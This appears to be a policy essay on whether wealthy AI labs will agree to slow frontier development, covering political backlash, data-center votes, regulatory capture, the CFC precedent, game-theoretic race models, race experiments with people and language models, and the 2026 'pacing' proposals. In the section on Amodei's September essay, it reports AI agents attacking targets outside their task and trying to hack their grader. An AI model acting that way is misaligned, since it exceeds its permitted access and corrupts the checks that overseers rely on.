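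Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its views on safety added to its risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it less favorably in decisions about contracts and its employees' visas. It listed several disputes already under way, including the Pentagon's supply-chain label and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and said export controls could return. It still expected to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

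Companies list almost every imaginable danger in an S-1, because investors can sue over risks that a company hid. Anthropic's warning of a backlash therefore shows little about how likely one is. But Anthropic was already in court with the government, and Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic also warned that people might use its public statements about AI risks against it in court. A lab that says less avoids some of this trouble, so the political risks give companies a reason to keep quiet about danger.

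### The data center votes and the Sanders–Casar bill

Most voters never see a frontier lab, but they can see data centers and the electricity bills they blame on them. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that several towns there banned data centers outright. Others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power of the one-gigawatt sites the leading labs want.

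The issue also helped candidates for higher office. Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. In Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax break for data centers that is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium during her campaign (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

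Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes these results to anger about utility costs and pollution. The voters were mostly not asking for safer AI models. Amodei thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, and in June he said AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause. If companies did that, they might remove much of the opposition without making any model safer.

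Local bans are also a poor way to slow frontier AI development. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, and a shortage of data centers raises the cost of compute for hospitals and universities as well as for the labs. Still, if bans spread to whole states, they could slow training more than anything the labs have promised. The labs have signed contracts for unbuilt capacity, so even a lab with guaranteed funding could have nowhere to put its chips.

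The boldest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

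The narrower version has a better chance because lawmakers could support it without banning products their constituents already use. It would also cover research inside labs, which Amodei's June plan mostly would not. People who worry about their electricity bills and people who worry about superintelligence want different things, but both could vote for a candidate who promises to stop the companies for a while. That promise becomes more persuasive as the labs get richer.

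### Whether a call for caution protects the leaders

Critics on the left and right have accused Amodei of asking for rules that would help his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would force other labs to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to and to stop asking permission to "form a cartel". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says the companies don't need to capture the regulations because they originated them.

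Rules can protect a leading company in two ways. They can add costs that are small for a large company but heavy for a smaller one. If testing cost every lab $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its revenue, while a challenger with $500 million in revenue would pay 20%. Rules can also slow every company equally, which keeps the leader in front.

The first of these worries is weaker than it looks. A challenger needs many billions of dollars for compute to reach the frontier, so $100 million for testing would make little difference to its chances. Long delays would hurt it more, because it would have to keep paying its staff while it waited for permission to sell anything. A law could reduce that problem by giving testers a deadline.

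The second criticism is harder to answer. A slowdown that covered every lab would let Anthropic keep its customers, which is why a sincere lab would ask for one instead of stopping alone. Since sincere concern and commercial self-interest could both lead to the same proposal, critics need evidence that would differ depending on the motive.

| What to watch | If the lab mainly wants to protect its lead | If it mainly fears the technology |
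|---|---|---|
| The lab falls behind its rivals | It loses interest in regulation | It still asks for regulation |
| A rule blocks its own best model | It seeks an exception | It accepts the decision |
| Lawmakers exempt small companies | It objects | It agrees, unless those companies have dangerous models |
| Lawmakers make labs pay for more of the harm they cause | It objects | It accepts at least some of the cost |

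Anthropic passes the test on small companies. Amodei points out that the California and New York laws, both of which Anthropic supported, exempt small companies entirely. The exemption hardly hurts Anthropic, since few companies with under $500 million in revenue compete with it at the frontier, but a company trying to burden newcomers would not have supported it. Anthropic's record on liability is less impressive. None of the main elements of Amodei's June plan would make labs pay for harm, although Anthropic does support civil penalties for unsafe practices. Critics from opposite sides both want something that Amodei left out. Karpf prefers stricter enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, and Sacks relies on product liability.

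Anthropic hasn't yet faced the other two tests. It did support caution in 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI, but it had much less to lose then. No US regulator has used powers like those in Amodei's plan to block one of its models. Its rivals Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf, and neither wants to preserve Anthropic's lead. Their support makes it less likely that the plan mainly favors one company, though it could still favor all the existing labs over newcomers.

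Sacks also argues that caution is already good business, because customers dislike unpredictable models and victims can sue. This is true for harms to customers, but not for a catastrophe whose damage no lab could pay for. Where caution is already good business, a law requiring it would cost the labs little.

### How the makers of CFCs came to accept limits

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best-known case of producers accepting strict limits on a profitable product. Companies used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they don't burn and are not very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

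DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. When the threat of further rules faded after 1980, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes, and the industry lobbied against new limits.

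In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and an environmental group's lawsuit was pushing the US government to act. American producers faced the possibility of strict rules at home while their European competitors carried on as before. In September 1986 the industry's main American lobby group endorsed international limits, and DuPont supported them too. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a producer could not escape the limits just by moving abroad.

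DuPont still did not want to stop completely. In early March 1988 it refused a request from three senators to keep its 1975 promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also falling over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out the gases. Governments then strengthened the treaty, and developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

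Self-interest was part of why DuPont supported limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from selling substitutes, which cost more and which fewer companies could make. Historians disagree about how far ahead it was in developing them. But the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer whatever DuPont's reasons were, and it would have been a mistake to reject the limits because a large company stood to gain from them. People should likewise judge Amodei's proposals by how well they would work.

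DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once the evidence was strong, regulation at home looked likely, and an agreement could bind its competitors. AI companies now face some of the same pressure. Several states have passed different laws, and Leading the Future wants one national rulebook partly for the same reason DuPont wanted one international treaty. But a single rule can be stricter or weaker than those it replaces, and the CFC makers accepted a strict one only after scientists had measured the damage.

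The comparison fails in other ways that make limits on AI harder to achieve. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their revenue from their models. Google is more like DuPont, since most of its revenue comes from advertising, but there is little sign that it has pressed harder for limits than Anthropic has. DuPont could also sell its customers another gas that kept their food cold. A lab can sell a better-tested model, but some of the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. For example, a model that helps a bank find and repair security flaws can also help a thief find them.

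CFCs were easier to regulate than AI is. Governments could count the tonnes leaving a small number of factories, and scientists could check the total by measuring the air. Governments can count compute too, but better methods let labs build more capable models with the same chips, so a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, whereas governments expect AI to decide future wars. DuPont lost little by waiting for the science, and decided to stop making CFCs fourteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer. AI companies plan their next models on a timescale of months.

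## What models and experiments say about restraint between rivals

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because a treaty would bind its competitors too. Labs that agree to slow down without a treaty or law must enforce the agreement themselves. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### When a promise between two labs holds

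Suppose two equal labs choose every quarter whether to hold back or race. Each earns C if both hold back and P if both race. If only one races, it earns D and its rival earns less than P. (These letters are separate from the ones in earlier formulas.) D is larger than C because the lone racer takes customers from its rival, and C is larger than P because a race costs both labs money. If they chose only once, both would race.

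Because they choose again every quarter, each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race forever after a breach. A lab that breaks the promise gains D − C straight away and loses C − P in every later quarter. Let w be the weight it gives to next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. Its later losses are worth (C − P) × w / (1 − w) today, and they are at least as large as the gain if

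w ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

If D is 16, C is 10 and P is 8, a lab that breaks the promise gains 6 in the first quarter and loses 2 in every later quarter. The promise holds if the lab values a dollar next quarter at 75 cents or more today (w ≥ 0.75).

| Case | D | C | P | Lowest w at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Every payoff doubles | 32 | 20 | 16 | 0.75 |
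| Racing alone pays more | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.83 |
| Racing together pays less | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 |

Doubling every payoff makes a breach twice as tempting and its consequences twice as bad, so the threshold doesn't move. A lab that delays alone loses more as revenue grows, as the earlier arithmetic for Anthropic showed, but an agreement that lasts also becomes more valuable. Revenue therefore matters through its effect on the relative sizes of the payoffs. If customers rush to the best model and stay there, D rises compared with C and restraint gets harder. If a race forces labs to cut prices and buy expensive short-term compute, P falls and restraint gets easier.

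The absolute size of revenue matters if a lab's leaders also care about something that doesn't grow with sales. Suppose a race would earn each lab 8, but its leaders dislike the extra danger as much as losing 4. Then P is 4 and the threshold is 0.5. If all the money doubles but their dislike of the danger stays the same, the payoffs become 32, 20 and 12, and the threshold rises to 0.6.

The weight w depends on more than interest rates. A lab that discounts the future at 10% a year has a w of about 0.98 per quarter, far above the threshold. But if it also sees a 30% chance each quarter that somebody wins the race for good, its w drops to about 0.68 and the promise fails. If the labs also expected all the payoffs to grow by 10% a quarter even while they held back, the effect would be the same as raising w by 10%, just enough for the promise to hold again.

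Meeting the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that expects its rival to race will still do best by racing.

### Whether a shared danger restrains the labs

Economists' models produce opposite results on whether rival labs become more careful when a disaster would ruin them both. The shared risk gives them a reason to, but its effect depends on how much one lab can reduce the danger by slowing down.

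*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady pace, but more slowly than the capability of a firm that races. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever.

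They compare constant racing with a pattern they call pacing. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader normally waits for it, unless safety knowledge is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile. Once level, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed, α the yearly growth in profits that a firm gets from its own racing, β the yearly loss it suffers from its rival's racing, and h the yearly rate of disaster once capability has outrun safety. If h is constant, pacing is stable when

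h ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β),

and constant racing is stable when

h ≤ (1 − g) × α.

For example, suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, α is 20% and β is 10%. When the disaster rate is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, they can sustain either pacing or constant racing. Above 10%, they can't sustain constant racing, because a leader gains by slowing to a safe speed for a while even if its rival never does. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as a racing firm, both cutoffs would halve.

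In the middle range, whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, but that is enough to make it race. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down first.

As in the simpler game, doubling both firms' profits does not change these cutoffs. But the model requires profits in a joint race to grow more slowly than the firms' discount rate. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, though no company can do so for long. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took losses to society into account.

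Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a larger catastrophe would not deter the competitors. Tan models a race in which the winner takes almost everything. A simplified version shows why the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the first lab to deploy has an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each lab loses X. Deploying first is worth 80 − 0.2X on average. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.2X, because the rival would run the same risk. Deploying first is therefore better by 80, however large X is.

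The two models differ mainly in how the rival behaves. In Tan's race, the rival will go ahead anyway, so a lab that waits gives up the prize without preventing the disaster. In the other model, the rival can respond to restraint by holding back too. Tan makes a similar distinction about a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes competitors who can still choose whether to start a race. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

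Today's market doesn't look much like a race with a single winner, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have very large sales. When the lab in second place can also earn a lot, a lab loses less by letting a rival go first. In the simplified example, if the second lab could still earn 60 when no disaster happened, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 80 to 32. For this reason, Tan proposes sharing the prize, along with making labs pay for the damage they cause. But a lab that expected its next model to take over the whole market would ignore current sales, and the race would then look more like Tan's single-winner race.

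### How the value of winning changes the race

Gan's racing model lies between these extremes. Three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Each lab keeps some value whoever wins, and the labs also compete for a prize. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

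In the main scenario, the three labs put half their compute into this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. All three figures are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to put in half their compute. The useful results come from changing one assumption at a time.

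If a common rule set one research share for all three, and chose it to maximize their combined value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The labs want something so different from what they would choose together because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while it keeps all of its better chance at the prize. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of everything at stake, and a number κ for how much an early arrival improves the odds, a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the accumulated risk by at least

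N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

With Gan's figures this comes to 8.3% a month, whereas a common rule accepts a delay that saves only 0.25%. The formula depends only on the prize's share of the total, so doubling both the prize and the value that labs keep regardless would change nothing. If the prize fell from half of the total to a quarter, the three labs would spend about 8% of their compute on the research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. At three quarters, they would spend 95% and the chance would reach 81%.

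If one lab alone cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab, but it would still be an enormous benefit if the scenario's numbers were right. The restrained lab has a much smaller chance of winning the prize.

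Full openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule would. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain from hurrying. Gan points out that in practice labs publish after a delay and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish. Today's open-weight models fall far short of full openness, because a company can release a model's weights without explaining how it made the model.

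The size of the effects depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the labs never choose to spend half their compute on research, however strong or weak the competition. People who think the danger is small can therefore conclude little from these results.

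Spending more on safety helps, but the labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. This is one reason to expect commitments that cover only audits and safety controls to do little to slow the labs. Gan applies the model to one such commitment, the White House Accord.

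### How many labs are racing

Extra competitors make a promise harder to keep, because each lab's share of the benefits of cooperation shrinks while the reward for cheating does not. In the repeated game, suppose the labs split a total of 20 each quarter if they all hold back and 16 if they all race, while a lab that races alone still takes 16. With two labs, these are the original payoffs, and w must be at least 0.75 for the promise to hold. With four, each lab earns 5 from restraint and 4 from racing, and w must be at least 0.92.

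Gan finds the same direction in the racing model, keeping each lab's compute the same as others join.

| Number of labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures assume that, at a given pace, extra labs don't add danger. If each new lab does add danger, the labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one lab to five.

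Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed instead. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk that AGI brings disaster. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would leave them worse off on average. A firm can be stuck in this position because stopping alone would leave the danger in place and give the prize to a rival.

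More money per firm always brings AGI sooner in this model, but it can make the arrival safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Of these models, this one comes closest to addressing what a richer industry would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

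*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models, in which adding teams also increases the danger, with an exception. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses once how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner took 70% of the possible precautions, the chance of disaster is 30%.

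The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. A number e, which the authors call enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, n teams produce a disaster with probability

1 − μ / (e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

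| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the bottom right figure from 67% to 45%, so caring less about who wins makes everyone safer, much as a smaller prize does. As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

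### What labs can see of each other

In the last table, the teams become more dangerous as they learn more. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1, it takes 30% of them if its lead is 0.3 and all of them if its lead is 1 or more. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead follows a similar logic.

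Fudenberg and Koh conclude, by contrast, that secrecy can undermine restraint. They suppose that a firm can improve a model internally for some time before its rival sees it. A firm that breaks a promise to go slowly can then build up a lead that the rival cannot undo when it finds out. A longer delay before discovery allows a larger lead, which makes breaking the promise more tempting. If the danger is low, restraint fails however quickly firms discover a breach, and if it is high, restraint can survive any delay. At levels of danger in between, restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough.

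A small change in the danger can greatly change that limit. In the earlier example, g is one half, α is 20%, β is 10% and the discount rate is 15%. If the rate of disaster is 6% a year once capability outruns safety, pacing survives a lag of up to about two years. If the rate is 5.2%, the longest lag it survives is only about five months. If the market moved ten times as fast, so that all these yearly rates were ten times higher, the two-year limit would shrink to about two and a half months. AI labs can keep a model to themselves for nearly that long, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

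The two results are compatible because they involve different information and different chances to act on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions only once, so a team can learn how close the others are but can't use that information to enforce a promise. In the repeated models, a lab that learns of cheating can respond. Rivals therefore need to know whether a lab is keeping to an agreed pace, but they don't need to know how close it is to overtaking them. An embedded evaluator could report whether the lab is complying without revealing much about how close it is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using such evaluators to shorten the lag.

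### People in a laboratory race

The theories assume that labs calculate their best choice correctly. Experiments can test whether people do, at least in a much simpler race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, whatever the other player did.

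The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could lose everything, with a chance that rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

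Players in the 90% risk group had strong reasons to avoid a full race. In a nine-round game, two players who always played safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always played unsafe would average 6.8. Yet players in this group chose unsafe development 56% of the time, the same as in the 60% group, compared with 64% in the 10% group. The researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices.

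The rules help explain this, because they made a small lead worth so much that the maximum risk hardly mattered. If one player chooses unsafe development once in nine rounds and the other never does, the first wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even in the most dangerous group. That player can expect about 99 units, and the other gets 8.6.

People responded most to their rival's last move. The odds that they would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the repeated game, in which one breach leads to another. The experiment can't prove that the rival's move caused the response, because both players' choices also depended on what had happened earlier.

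The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and each extra step of lead lowered the odds of that choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often. The idea that labs take more risks when they fall behind is plausible, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

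In the experiment, only a winner could suffer from its own unsafe choices, so the loser was always safe. A real catastrophe would also harm the careful lab and everyone outside the industry.

### Language models in the same race

Both researchers also helped repeat the experiment with AI models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human players from the original experiment with 60 players from each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, 73% for Gemini-3-Flash and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the highest of the seven.

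Players with similar averages could behave differently. People varied widely and could be cautious, aggressive or quick to copy a rival, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but did not share their strong response to the rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 did respond mainly to that move, but it played safe far more often than people did.

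The researchers also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position. When GPT-5-nano was told to act like a risk-taker, the leader chose unsafe development more often than the player in last place. The researchers suspect this happened because players who take more risks tend to end up in front. If so, the result is weak evidence about how being ahead affects a player's choices.

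Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This isn't a good test of the theories about how the number of players matters, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too.

The models' instructions affected their choices far more than their position in the race did. Among the models given a full range of personalities, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points between the very cautious personality and the very bold one. The models may not all have understood the game. An eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race. Pham and colleagues did not give the seven main models the same full test, and those seven are older or smaller than the best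 models now on sale. For now, the results are better evidence of how language models respond to prompts than of how AI companies behave.

### Steady sales, newcomers and unequal labs

A frontier lab sells its existing models throughout the race. Gan leaves out this income and counts only what the labs have at the end. Fudenberg and Koh include profits during the race, but only profits that depend on who is ahead. In the repeated game, if each lab earned an extra 20 every quarter whatever happened, D, C and P would rise to 36, 30 and 28, but the threshold would still be 0.75. The extra income gives a lab no added reason to keep its promise, because the lab receives it either way.

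Steady sales do give a lab a reason for restraint if a race could end the business. Suppose each quarter of racing, by one lab or both, carries a 5% chance of a disaster that puts both out of business. Without steady sales, a lab with a w of 0.6 would break the promise, because cheating is worth 26.6 to it in total and restraint is worth 25. If steady sales add 20 a quarter, cheating is worth 73.1 and restraint 75, so the lab keeps the promise. Revenue can therefore support restraint when the disaster would end that revenue and one lab's breach would make the disaster more likely.

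Newcomers make restraint harder to sustain. None of the race models lets a new lab enter after the others slow down, and the race experiments also had a fixed number of players. If holding back gave a newcomer time to take some of the labs' customers, C might fall from 10 to 9, and the threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.88. Even two labs that trusted each other completely might then not hold back for long, since Chinese developers and large technology companies are already close enough to benefit.

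Differences between labs may be the greatest obstacle to restraint. Gan compares identical labs, and the players in the human experiment started in equal positions. Suppose instead that a leader earns 14 a quarter if both labs hold back, 18 if it races alone and 11 if both race. It will keep a promise to hold back if its w is at least 0.57. A challenger might earn 4 if both hold back, 10 if it races alone and 5 if both race. Because holding back keeps it in second place, it earns more when both race than when both hold back, so it won't keep the promise at any w below 1.

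The leader could share some of its income while both hold back. If it gave up 2 a quarter, the challenger would earn 6 from restraint and need a w of 0.8, while the leader would need 0.86. The agreement would become possible, but the leader would have more reason to break it. In the pacing pattern that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader instead makes its concession by waiting until its rival has drawn level. The leader would give up less in a slowdown that kept every lab in its present position, but the labs behind would have less reason to accept it.

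## The attempt to agree on a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several rival labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Their companies had billions of dollars in sales to protect, and the episode came closer than any before it to testing whether labs that earn this much can agree to slow down together.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published his appeal on September 12, about a week after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported on the day of Pachocki's call that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, then resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with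 people's lives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the program that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this forecast.

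He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, every frontier lab would take in embedded evaluators, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the rest was a request to others. Evaluators don't slow a lab down by themselves, but they could show whether it was keeping a promise to go slower.

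Sam Altman replied within a day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Both replies appear in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Trent (2026), who suspects that pacing mostly protects the leaders, reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. Parekh adds Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to those in favor. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, disagreed, and Washington called the whole thing a hoax.

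Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown of its own. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to keep people's confidence in American AI companies, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. But neither his public reply nor Musk's named a speed, a limit or a date, so there was not yet a specific commitment that a lab could break.

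### Whether a lab could simply slow down alone

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, objected that the labs were already free to slow down and did not need permission to form a cartel. He was right about much of this, since a company can test a model for longer, move staff to safety work or let in evaluators without permission. Both Anthropic and OpenAI did some of this in the autumn.

The usual answer is that a lab that slows down alone loses its place to rivals who are no more careful. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), put rough numbers on this. Suppose a lab's leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it and 60% if somebody else does. If they stop, the chance of a good outcome is 60%, but if they continue and have an even chance of building it first, it is 70%.

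That calculation assumes the lab's presence doesn't make anyone else hurry. If competition from the lab lowers both chances by 10 points, to 70% and 50%, the average falls to 60% and the lab has gained nothing by continuing. So the argument depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the others, which nobody has measured well. It also depends on how careful the lab thinks it is, and most labs will rate themselves favorably.

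Others reject the argument altogether. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He is among those who want the labs to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against this idea, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it.

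Anthropic's S-1 gave investors little reason to expect the company to halt alone. The company insisted that pacing cover the whole industry. In Mowshowitz's reading, it also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build better AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with slowing down alone for long.

### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

If one lab can't slow down much unless the others do too, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to it. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. In other cases they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to improve models more slowly could look like a limit on output, and customers who proved it cost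 them money could claim three times their losses.

Safety is a poor defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services. Agreements to hold back technology have also been challenged in court. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, which harmed the public, a slowdown in AI would be meant to protect it, but a judge would still have to examine what the labs had agreed not to do.

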